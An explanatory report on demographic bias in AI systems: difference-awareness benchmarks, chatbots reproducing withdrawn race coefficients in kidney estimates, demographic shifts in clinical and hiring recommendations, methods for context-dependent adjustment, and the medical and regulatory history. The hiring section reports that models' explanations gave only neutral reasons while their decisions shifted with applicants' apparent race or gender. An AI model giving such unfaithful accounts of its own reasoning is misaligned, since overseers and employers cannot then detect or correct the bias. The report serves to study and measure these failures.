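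This answers the charge of hidden bias well, but the name "awareness" is still a problem because it implies that a model with a low score has failed to detect something. A model that answers "no additional effort" may have detected the gap and applied a different principle. Wang and colleagues also don't fully follow their own advice, because their finding about capable models combines results from all eight sets. The case against treating everyone alike is strongest when it relies only on the four factual sets.

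Even the facts are specific to a place and time. Four of the eight sets concern the United States, and the legal set reflects American law at the end of 2024, so a later court ruling could make a correct answer wrong.

### Scores for newer models

The models in that test are now about two years old. In October 2026, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* reported results for ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. The paper covers only the four value sets because its authors thought a wrong answer to a factual question might just show a gap in the model's knowledge.

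The table gives DiffAware for these three models. The first number in each cell is for the plain question, and the second is for the same question with the added instruction "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes."

| Set | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Offensive statements | 0.13 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.26 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
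| Affirmative action | 0.12 → 0.05 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.77 → 0.05 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.56 → 0.28 | 0.63 → 0.24 | 0.40 → 0.02 |

With the plain question, DiffAware was below 0.65 in 11 of the 12 cases, while CtxtAware was at least 0.79 in 10 of them. Newer models therefore still tend to treat groups alike when the correct answer in these sets is to distinguish between them. On affirmative action, however, GPT-5.6 Luna often favored one group even when the benchmark's correct answer was to treat them equally.

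The instruction lowered DiffAware in 10 of the 12 cases, so the effect Wang and colleagues found in 2024 persists in newer models. However, GLM-5.1 got much better at recognizing which offensive statement does more harm. Some of the change may come from asking twice, because the models answered once before they saw the instruction. The researchers also tried repeating the question without an instruction, but their tables appear to mix up the labels for that version and another, so the two effects are hard to separate.

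These scores probably understate what the models can do. Each model had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason first, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

Scores also depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports scores for Gemma-2 9b under 22 combinations of prompts. Its DiffAware ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 on affirmative action and from 0.14 to 0.71 on the factual questions about occupations. A developer could therefore cite a score to support calling this model either blind to group differences or good at recognizing them.

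*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* also tested whether the shortcut of equal treatment explains the low scores. The researchers gave seven open models the same questions with a label calling for either equal or different treatment, and recorded which neurons, the small computing units inside a model, responded to each label. Then they asked the questions without a label. Half of the 2,000 questions called for equal treatment, but in six of the models the neurons linked to equal treatment were the more active set on over 70% of all the questions. In Llama 3.1, they were more active on 1,963 questions.

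Switching off these neurons hurt the models' answers much more than switching off random ones, so these neurons seem to affect the result. But comparing the total activity of two sets of neurons is a rough way to measure what a model favors. DiffAware also usually rose when the researchers asked models to decide, before answering, whether group membership mattered, which is simpler evidence for the explanation.

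### Withdrawn race formulas in chatbot answers

Medicine is a good place to test for the opposite error, applying an irrelevant group difference. Medical societies have withdrawn specific race formulas on known dates, but much of the text models are trained on is older and still recommends them.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each of nine questions five times between May and August 2023. Two physicians checked all 45 answers from each model for discredited claims about race.

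All four models gave some race-based answers about kidney and lung function. Both OpenAI models sometimes defended the race coefficient for kidney function with the old claim about muscle mass. Race came up in answers about kidney function even when the question was just "How do I calculate eGFR?" In answers about lung capacity, it came up only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. Every model also gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness, but all correctly rejected the idea that white people have larger brains.

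The physicians' ratings combine different kinds of error. There is no racial difference in skin thickness, so an answer that describes one is false. But GPT-4's statement that normal lung values tend to be 10% to 15% lower for Black people is close to the average difference researchers have measured. A model that denied this difference would have avoided a bad rating but been factually wrong. GPT-4's mistake was to present the difference as a norm, and the lung societies had endorsed a single averaged norm only that year.

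Answers also varied between attempts, so five tries can reveal a fault but are too few to show how large it is. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the fault in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white) and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted the standard kidney equation, with a race term, to the answers to find the race coefficient each model was in effect using.

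| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| 2021 equation | None |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the withdrawn coefficient, while Claude's coefficient was larger than that in either old equation. A multiplier of 1.227 would raise an eGFR of 18 to 22, enough to keep a Black patient from accruing waiting time for a transplant. Gemini's estimates hardly depended on race. Han and colleagues also found race-based assumptions in the models' estimates of lung function.

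GPT-4's estimates were too high even without the race effect. The 2021 equation gave the invented patients an average eGFR of 92.7, while GPT-4 gave them 111.7. Half of the patients were Black, so GPT-4's average works out to roughly 104 for white patients and 120 for Black patients. Removing the race effect would still have left GPT-4 overestimating kidney function by about 11 points on average, which made it unsuitable for this purpose.

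Although Han and colleagues published their results in April 2026, the three models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may have stopped using the coefficient, or may run a calculator instead of guessing, which helps only if the calculator contains the right formula. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) shows code that a model wrote to calculate kidney function with one of the old equations. The paper marks the code as substantially wrong because it lacks the factor for sex, but leaves in a race coefficient of 1.212. The coefficient is part of the old equation, so the code could pass a check for correct arithmetic while using a formula that American laboratories have been told to abandon.

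### Clinical advice that changes with a label

A model can also treat patients differently without using any formula. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. They changed only the description of the patient, such as race, gender, sexuality, income or housing, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary by the CODEX team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and more often offered CT or MRI scans to patients labeled high-income.

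*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also reports that each case appeared in 32 versions and that all nine models showed these patterns. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. A patient with a broken wrist might get a psychiatric referral because of how they answered a question about sexuality.

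A model may be right to change its recommendation when a patient's demographic label changes. For example, a doctor may have good reason to admit a patient who has nowhere to recover. Omar and colleagues therefore also compared the models' recommendations with what doctors would advise, and the differences had no basis in clinical reasoning or guidelines. This makes their evidence stronger than that from a test that counts every change as bias.

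*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports that the older model GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death for 56.5% of white patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. The review treats this gap as a possible sign of racial bias. But the example doesn't compare the predictions with how many patients in each group died, so the gap could be too large, too small or about right.

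A model is easier to judge when real rates are available. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, from May 2026, describes 36,000 invented patient cases that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for 18 conditions. Compared with US disease statistics, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. Some of these conditions may be more common in Black Americans, but the models greatly exaggerated any such difference. Medical students who practiced on these cases could learn to suspect the conditions too readily in Black patients and to miss them in others.

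The groups that models treat differently depend partly on the country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that their answers varied with a patient's sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Qwen more often recommended transferring uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

Instructions work better against this kind of error than against excessive sameness, but they don't remove it. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

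### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

In earlier hiring studies, researchers gave a model pairs of resumes that differed only in the applicant's name. Telling the model not to discriminate was enough to leave almost no difference between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held in conditions closer to a real workplace.

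They used real resumes from information technology, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The instructions worked when the prompt contained little other text. Under that condition, the open models' interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by no more than about two percentage points.

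Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared even with the instructions still in place. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

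When gaps emerged, they always favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases probably don't explain them. Karvonen and Marks don't identify the cause. The developers' training against discrimination might have overcorrected, but the experiment can't show this.

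The gaps also appeared and disappeared with small changes to the task. In the three commercial models, asking for an explanation before the decision eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An employer who found no bias with one version of the prompt would have little assurance that the next version was unbiased.

The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and with another model, and found none. They also looked at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model gave only neutral reasons for those decisions too.

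Removing names from resumes isn't a reliable solution. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college alumni network. Some open models then favored graduates of Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. College names may also signal prestige or location, so this result is less clearly about race than the one based on names.

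Changing the models' internal calculations did work. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's internal activity on text about Black and white people, and did the same for men and women. The average difference in each comparison gave them a direction that represented race or gender inside the model. While the model processed a resume, they shifted its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points in the four open models they tested. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

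This method deliberately limits a model's use of race and gender, which suits decisions about who gets an interview. But it might cause errors in other tasks, such as answering a question about the military draft, where the difference between men and women matters. Karvonen and Marks didn't test the edited models on such questions. Someone would have to decide when to apply the edit.

### Why one bias score is not enough

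In the hiring study, a good model gives the same answer when the applicant's group changes, while half the questions in Wang and colleagues' difference-awareness benchmark require the answer to depend on the group. Both tests are reasonable for the decisions they cover. Problems arise when a developer combines such results into one number or relies on only one kind of test.

A single score leaves out a lot about how the models did on the affirmative action set. The table gives the number of questions they got wrong, calculated from the scores in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* and taking the benchmark's answers as correct. There were 1,000 questions of each kind.

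| | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna, told to be unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Wrong when groups called for different treatment | 708 | 232 | 952 |
| Wrong when groups called for equal treatment | 52 | About 560 | 0 |

Kimi and GPT-5.6 Luna were almost equally accurate, but Kimi usually failed to distinguish between groups when it should have, while GPT-5.6 Luna often distinguished between them when it shouldn't have. Telling both models to pay more attention to group differences might improve Kimi but would probably make GPT-5.6 Luna worse.

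The instruction to be unbiased stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from favoring a group in any of the equal-treatment questions, but it also eliminated nearly all of the distinctions that the benchmark counted as correct. A test with only equal-treatment questions would have shown accuracy rising from about 44% to 100%. CtxtAware alone would also have been misleading, since it rose from 0.58 to 1.00 even though the model made only 48 correct distinctions.

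Multiple-choice questions don't measure differences in answer quality, and two people can get the same advice in answers of unequal quality. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in longer answers. They found that reinforcement learning, a common form of training in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, improved overall quality but widened the gap between groups. The separate model that gave the scores rated the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person, which may partly explain the wider gap.

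Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labeled each pair by whether that difference should affect the answer. They could then train a model to give equally good answers where the difference was irrelevant, and check separately that it still adapted where the difference mattered. The labels follow a policy they developed with subject experts, so the results depend on the experts' judgment about which differences matter.

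## Methods for deciding from context whether to adjust

A general instruction such as "be unbiased" or "show diverse groups" pushes a model in the same direction on every request. A system that adjusts conditionally must first determine whether the request calls for an adjustment. Researchers have tried having the system look up facts, asking the model a separate question, retraining the model, and leaving the choice to the user.

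### Looking up the facts before drawing

Wan and colleagues measured how much diversity instructions reduce accuracy and proposed a remedy called Fact-Augmented Intervention. When a prompt combines a request for a historical group with a diversity instruction, the language model GPT-4o identifies which races or genders took part, using either what it learned in training or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. It adds these facts to the prompt, and DALL·E 3 generates the image from the longer version.

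The researchers also tried telling the language model to think step by step. Sometimes it correctly reasoned that only men had taken part in an event, but then planned how to change that because the diversity instruction was still in the prompt. The table compares the approaches on race. Involved accuracy is the share of racial groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out, and each accuracy column shows results for one of the two diversity instructions.

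| Added to the diversity instruction | Accuracy, "diverse groups" | Accuracy, "if all individuals can be" | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% | 56.4% | 2.0–2.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% | 1.5–1.6 |
| Recalled facts | 66.1% | 60.9% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Retrieved facts | 68.6% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Retrieved facts raised involved accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points, which Wan and colleagues report as a relative gain of over 22%. The resulting images were more accurate than those made without a diversity instruction, which scored 64.9%. Recalled facts helped less, and with one of the instructions they did worse than step-by-step reasoning.

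The test favored the retrieved version, though, because Wan and colleagues had used GPT-4o and the same kind of Wikipedia search to write the benchmark's correct answers. A mistake in Wikipedia could therefore count as correct. The results show that DALL·E 3 draws more accurately when the prompt contains the facts, but they are weaker evidence that a search will find the right facts for other subjects. The older Stable Diffusion 2.0 couldn't use the method because the longer prompts made its pictures meaningless.

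Friedrich and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about the likely gender and ancestry of a subject, such as a pope or a farmer. It did this several times, and a majority vote decided which traits to vary. With prompts rewritten this way, Stable Diffusion 3.5 added fewer people who didn't belong and left out fewer who did than when traits were varied at random. All the test subjects were historical, so the experiment can't show whether the method still produces varied pictures of present-day farmers.

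That test had only 60 prompts, and a majority vote measures how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are true. A database search can check some answers, such as a Wikidata search for kings of France, which returns only men. But people also make mistakes when they compile such lists. Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark includes "Olympic medal winner" among the subjects with a fixed race, presumably by accident.

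An unnecessary adjustment can also have drawbacks unrelated to history. *FairImagen* (2025), which proposes another way to diversify pictures, reports that stronger corrections can change a picture's background and style.

### Asking first whether the group matters

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* proposes a two-stage method, called Distinguish-Decide, for questions of value that looking up facts doesn't settle, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit Black teachers. The model first receives the question along with two principles from John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about helping the least advantaged. It labels the question "liberty" or "difference" to indicate whether group membership is relevant. Then it answers the original question with that label as context.

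The researchers compared Distinguish-Decide with asking the model directly, asking it to reconsider, giving it only the two principles, and showing it one solved example of each kind. Distinguish-Decide had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 tests across ten models and four sets of value questions. DiffAware measures the share of real group differences that a model recognizes.

However, DiffAware excludes the questions that call for equal treatment. The next table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna chose "difference" in the first stage and the model's accuracy on all the questions. "Difference" is the correct label for half of the questions in each set. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced the model's labels with the correct ones or their opposites.

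| Set | Chose "difference" | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, two stages | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 28.0% | 57.1% | 68.9% | 72.8% | 66.6% |
| Offensive statements | 32.6% | 59.5% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 68.4% |
| Affirmative action | 96.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% | 85.9% | 27.0% |
| Cultural appropriation | 10.6% | 67.9% | 60.5% | 82.3% | 49.6% |

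GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware rose on all four sets, but its accuracy fell on two. On affirmative action, DiffAware rose from 0.77 to 0.90 mainly because the model became more likely to favor a group whether or not the question called for it. It favored a group in about 860 of the 1,000 questions that called for equal treatment, up from about 560. A developer who looked only at DiffAware would have counted this as an improvement.

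Nine of the ten models gave similarly lopsided labels, on average more uneven than an 80–20 split. Kimi-K2.6 chose "difference" for only one of the 2,000 questions about cultural appropriation, while Llama 3 chose it for 98.9% of them. But when the researchers asked Llama 3 the same questions directly, it made only 15% of the distinctions it should have. Asking a model whether a group matters can therefore shift it from treating everyone alike to treating everyone differently.

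A reliable first stage would help with some questions. Correct labels raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on affirmative action to 85.9%. On offensive statements, though, that model did about equally well with correct and opposite labels, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the opposite ones. The labels may be part of the problem, because "liberty" and "difference" suit questions about who should get help but are little help in judging which of two jokes does more harm.

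Giving the model solved examples may be simpler. With one example of each kind, GPT-5.6 Luna was more accurate than with Distinguish-Decide on three of the four sets. The researchers consider this an unfair advantage because the examples came from the same datasets as the test questions. But a developer who knows which rule a model should follow can get the same advantage by writing examples of it.

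### Retraining the model

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, retrained small models to make better first-stage decisions. The model reads a question about groups, decides whether answering it requires recognizing a difference, and explains why in a few sentences. Before retraining, their main model, a version of Llama 3, answered yes 88.6% of the time, although yes was correct for only half of the questions. About a quarter of its replies were refusals or too vague to count.

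The training has three stages. First, a larger model, DeepSeek-Chat, receives 4,800 questions with the correct decisions and writes a short explanation for each. Llama 3 learns to imitate these explanations. This raised Llama 3's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2% but made some of its explanations more harmful, an effect that Pan and colleagues call harm drift. In their example, the question is whether a Catholic diocese may favor Catholics when it hires a director of religious education. The original model wrongly replies that only qualifications should count. The retrained model correctly says yes, but adds that Catholics understand morality better than other people.

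In the second stage, toxicity-scoring software compares the new explanations with the old ones to find such cases, and DeepSeek-Chat reviews those that seem worse. The review found 435 cases among 1,624 test questions. Most were severe, typically because the new explanation missed a harmful assumption that the original model had pointed out. In the third stage, DeepSeek-Chat writes safer explanations for these cases, and Llama 3 trains on them. The number of harmful cases then fell to 119, with accuracy at 68.8%.

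That drop is weak evidence that the model would explain itself safely elsewhere, because Pan and colleagues trained it on the same 435 questions before counting again. The gain in accuracy is more convincing, since nearly all of it came before the model saw any test questions. But Wang and colleagues meant these questions for evaluation, not training. Many are rewordings of one another, so versions of the same scenario may have ended up in both the training and test questions, which could help explain the retrained model's 97% accuracy on the value questions.

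All the improvement came on questions that call for equal treatment, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. On questions that call for a distinction, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%. Pan and colleagues' method mostly taught this model when to ignore group differences, although they present it as a way to correct models that ignore them. Demir and colleagues score the two kinds of question separately in their own tests, which makes such a result easy to spot.

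Better evidence for DART comes from 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. With GPT-4 as judge, the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%. Refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

Pan and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm from the start by giving DeepSeek-Chat stricter safety instructions. Harmful cases after the first stage fell from 435 to 182, but accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell from 71.6% to 59.6%. A model has to discuss a stereotype to explain why it is harmful, and strict instructions may discourage such discussion.

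### Showing options, asking and disclosing

When a request doesn't specify who should appear, the system can let the user decide. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google Translate. The Turkish phrase "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so the program offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor." This works well because there are only two options. An image generator that offered every combination of two genders and six racial groups would need 12 pictures, and more if it also varied age.

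*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads the prompt and suggests three traits the user might want to vary, with possible values for each. Someone still has to decide which categories to offer. The tool's instructions give five sample values for ethnicity, so users who accept its suggestions may not consider others.

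Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, have users choose the target distribution. A user might ask for pictures of doctors to match real statistics for the United States or the world, or to show equal shares of each group. If the user wants real statistics, a language model supplies the percentages, its sources and a rating of its own confidence. In one example, its figures for doctors are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. For a set of 20 pictures, the system would write 11 prompts for white doctors, four for Asian doctors, one for a Black doctor and four for others.

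For prompts with no relevant statistics, such as "a happy person," the system gives six skin types equal shares unless the user prefers another mix. It records the original prompt, the percentages, the sources and the rewritten prompts so that people can check what it did.

Nizam and Davis measure how closely the pictures match a target with

error = sum over all groups of (observed share − target share)²

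If the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, and the generator produces 70%, 20% and 10%, the error is 0.37² + 0.13² + 0.23², or about 0.21. A perfect match scores zero. The researchers calculate this error only for targets defined by skin tone, because they don't think anyone can reliably tell a person's race from appearance. For targets defined by race, they can check only whether skin tones shift in the expected direction, which they did in tests with 36 prompts.

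The language model's statistics are the weak point, because the model can state wrong figures confidently, and a cited source helps only if somebody reads it. A low error shows only that the pictures match the target, which may still not suit the user's purpose.

Asking users also has a drawback, since few people want to answer questions about demographics every time they request a picture. Asking makes the most sense when the answer would change the result and the system can't infer it from the prompt. Disclosure is less of a burden on users. The system could add a line under the picture explaining that it varied the people shown because the prompt didn't specify them, with a link to change this. The collage study suggested that giving reasons can also make users more open to diverse pictures.

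Offering users a choice of answers can mislead them when the question is factual. If a user asks who must register for the draft, a choice between "men" and "everyone" suggests that the legal requirement depends on the user's preference.

### Four requests, one procedure

A system can combine the useful parts of these methods into one procedure. It first identifies whether the request concerns a fact, concerns a value, or is open-ended. Then it checks whether the user or the setting already determines which group is relevant. Next, it looks for evidence that an adjustment would improve the answer, and for a better basis for the answer than group membership. Finally, it answers and discloses any adjustment it made.

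| | German soldier of 1943 | A nurse | Who must register for the US draft | Black patient's kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | Fact about a group | Open | Fact of law | Fact about one person |
| What determines the relevant group | The date and the army | Nothing | The law | The patient's record |
| Evidence that would justify an adjustment | Records of who served | The user's purpose | A law that treats groups differently | Smaller errors against measured filtration |
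| Result | No diversity instruction | Vary the pictures or ask | Distinguish by sex, not race | No race coefficient |

The prompt for a German soldier gives a date but no race, so a system that checks only whether the user described the person would diversify the picture. A system that also checks the setting would use the date to look up who served. Showing soldiers of other races would be justified only if records showed that enough of them served to appear in a small set of pictures. If 1% of an army came from some group, a random set of four soldiers would include a member of that group only about 4% of the time. Records of a small foreign unit would therefore justify showing its members when the user asks about that unit, but not including one in every set.

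A user can override the records by asking for a diverse cast, for example for a play. If the search finds nothing about who took part in an event, the system should label the people shown as a guess.

When a user asks for a picture of a nurse, nothing in the prompt determines who should appear, and no record can show that one depiction is correct. Evidence about the picture's purpose would justify an adjustment. Matching the workforce's actual demographics suits a news article about nursing, for example, but not a recruitment poster aimed at men. If the user states no purpose, a system that returns four pictures can vary them and let the user pick. A system that returns only one can ask the user or use a default that its developer has published.

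When a user asks who must register for the military draft, the text of the law determines whether the answer should distinguish between groups. Neither figures on who serves in the military nor an instruction to be fair would justify a distinction. Wang and colleagues treat the draft as applying only to men, but a system should check the current law, which may also set conditions such as age, and give the date of its source. The same answer should distinguish by sex and ignore race, so a single setting for how much attention to pay to groups can't work even within one question. If the user asks who *should* have to register, the question is about values, and the system can explain the main positions.

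The kidney patient's race is in the record, but that alone doesn't justify using it. The evidence would have to show that a race adjustment brings estimates closer to measured filtration than the best alternative does. When only creatinine is used, the evidence partly supports adjusting, because the old equation's typical error for Black participants was smaller with the race coefficient than without it. But the new equation that adds cystatin C doesn't use race and had almost no typical error for them.

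A language model should therefore use the current race-free equation, name it, and suggest a cystatin C test if the result is close to a cutoff. The 50-year-old man in the earlier example was above the cutoff for transplant waiting time with the old coefficient and below it with the 2021 equation, so his doctors would have good reason to measure his filtration directly.

This case also shows that checking whether a group difference matters is not enough. Black and white patients with the same kidney function do differ in average creatinine, so a model that checks only this could reasonably apply the old coefficient. It needs to check separately whether the difference is real and whether race is the best way to account for it.

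### How far the medical comparison goes

The kidney coefficient and Gemini's diversity adjustment both changed results without checking enough about each case. Researchers could test how well the coefficient worked by measuring people's kidney filtration, but no measurement can show how well an adjustment works for a picture of "a nurse." A developer can use a survey to find out what share of nurses are men, but would still have to decide whether the pictures should match that share.

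Another difference is that a kidney estimate can be wrong for one patient, whereas gender skew in generated pictures of nurses appears only across many pictures. A single picture of a male or female nurse isn't wrong, so a developer can correct the skew on average without giving any user a more accurate picture.

A patient's race is also on record before the equation is used. The record may be crude, but the patient can dispute it, and researchers can use it to compare errors between groups. A generated person has no ancestry or identity to record. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, explains that the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Google's tests therefore classify the perceived age, gender and skin tone of the people shown. One test looks for prompts where all the pictures fall into a single category, so it can detect a lack of variety but not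 errors about individual people.

A patient who loses transplant waiting time because of an equation may never find out, while someone who gets an unwanted picture can see it and try again. Millions of skewed pictures may still seriously affect the people who view them, but those effects are much harder to trace than a delayed transplant.

The comparison with medicine works best for language models that answer factual questions about real people. When GPT-4 reproduced the old race coefficient, researchers could detect it using medicine's equation. Historical pictures are an intermediate case, because records can show who belonged to a group but not what an unnamed member looked like. For a prompt like "a nurse," the closest medical parallel is the lung function norm, which depends on a choice to give four racial groups equal weight.

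In all of these cases, as in medicine, removing an adjustment doesn't make a system neutral. The kidney equation had a different error without the race coefficient, and an image generator without a diversity instruction reproduces the skew in its training data. Developers should also measure errors in both directions, since a model can get better at recognizing group differences while its overall accuracy falls, as happened with GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action.

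Medicine also made progress by replacing race with more directly relevant measures, such as cystatin C or high blood pressure. Image generators could similarly use the historical setting or the user's purpose, which are more informative than a general instruction to diversify.

The search for the most accurate adjustment doesn't carry over to open requests. Better data can improve a kidney equation, but it won't determine which nurse to draw when a user asks for a picture of one. The developer has to choose a target, publish it and give reasons that others can dispute.

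## Who sets the rules in medicine and in generative AI

In medicine, no one could remove race from every equation at once. Students, specialist societies, the transplant network and the federal government each changed the part they could, and the process has taken most of a decade. A company that runs a generative AI system usually decides alone and can change the default for all its users in a day.

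### From student protest to official advice

Medical students led the early campaign against race-based equations, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, and it gained momentum after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Students had little formal power. Toni Eyssallenne, the New York City health official, told Durham that professors at her medical school taught that Black and white people differ biologically. Exam questions were based on the same idea, and students who said they didn't practice race-based medicine failed their classes. But students could write papers with sympathetic professors. David Jones wrote the 2020 list of race corrections with his students, and several hospitals dropped the kidney coefficient soon after it came out.

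The kidney task force that followed could only recommend a new equation. But laboratories calculate eGFR automatically, so once a laboratory changes its software, every doctor who orders the test gets the new estimate, including doctors who have never heard of the task force.

The American Thoracic Society's advice to use the race-averaged lung norm is also only a recommendation, and Durham reports that race-based corrections remain in use. Practice varied before the reform as well. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a survey from around 1990 in which 53% of 181 American and Canadian laboratories made no correction for ethnicity, and most of the others used a fixed factor between 1.10 and 1.15. A Black patient's lungs could therefore be classed as normal at one laboratory and abnormal at another.

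New York doctors, nurses, researchers and community health workers formed the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms to get algorithms changed faster. Eyssallenne, who joined in 2022, says that changing one can take a decade or more, because experts must first write new guidelines and then get hospitals to follow them. The coalition wants medicine to be conscious of race rather than ignore it. Besides the 42 risk calculators that used race or ethnicity in March 2025, Durham counts 15 medications, five devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation. These uses still need review, and some may be justified, as the race term in the colorectal cancer model seems to be.

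Doctors and computer scientists worked on these questions with hardly any contact. Adibi and Sadatsafavi checked seven major policy documents from medical societies, including the kidney task force's report, and found that none cited the research on algorithmic fairness or used its terms. Likewise, only 519 of the 39,203 citations (1.3%) in papers from a leading fairness conference between 2022 and 2024 were to leading medical journals.

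### A rule with a deadline

The transplant network could require changes rather than just recommend them, because hospitals must follow its policies to list patients. Its waiting-time credit policy had a deadline of January 3, 2024, and required every kidney program to contact all of its registered candidates twice, first to tell them about the initiative and later to tell each one whether they qualified, as UNOS explains. Patients also helped write the rule, including Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient who sat on the committee that developed it.

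Some patients got their first explanation from the letter. Craig Merritt, a patient in Georgia, had noticed years earlier that his lab reports gave a separate result for Black patients. "I got Black kidneys, and everybody else got white kidneys," he told Durham. His doctors told him only that the calculation worked that way. In 2023 one of the hospitals that had listed him wrote to him about the new policy, and that November another told him that his waiting time had doubled. He received a kidney three days later. Jazmin Evans, who had spent four years on dialysis, learned of the race adjustment from a letter in March 2023. The credit brought her total waiting time to about eight years, and she had a transplant that July.

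The national study is much better evidence of the credit's effects than two patients' stories, but the stories show why notifying patients matters. Neither patient could have asked for lost time back without knowing that someone had adjusted the result. Programs can still request credit for a candidate even though the deadline has passed. The policy does not help patients who died before they could receive credit, and Durham found no database that counts them.

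Patients can also sue, and the network must now face the Black veteran's lawsuit over his place in the queue. A court can award money for a delay that a credit can't undo. But lawsuits are slow, and a patient may have to prove that the coefficient, rather than a late referral, caused the delay.

### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools." AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210* reproduces the text, which has three parts.

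- A hospital or insurer must not discriminate through its use of such a tool.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the two duties in May 2025. The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it applies to a paper flowchart and would apply to a chatbot that a hospital doctor uses to get an eGFR. It regulates the organization that uses the tool, while the FDA regulates companies that make medical devices.

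HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to hospitals and insurers, explains how the department would judge "reasonable efforts." HHS would expect more from a large hospital with its own technology staff than from a small practice. It would also consider whether the vendor had disclosed the tool's inputs and whether the hospital used the tool as its maker intended. HHS suggests, but does not require, testing tools in real use, letting staff override them and telling patients about tools that pose a risk. It expects race to attract more scrutiny than age, which more often has a clinical purpose.

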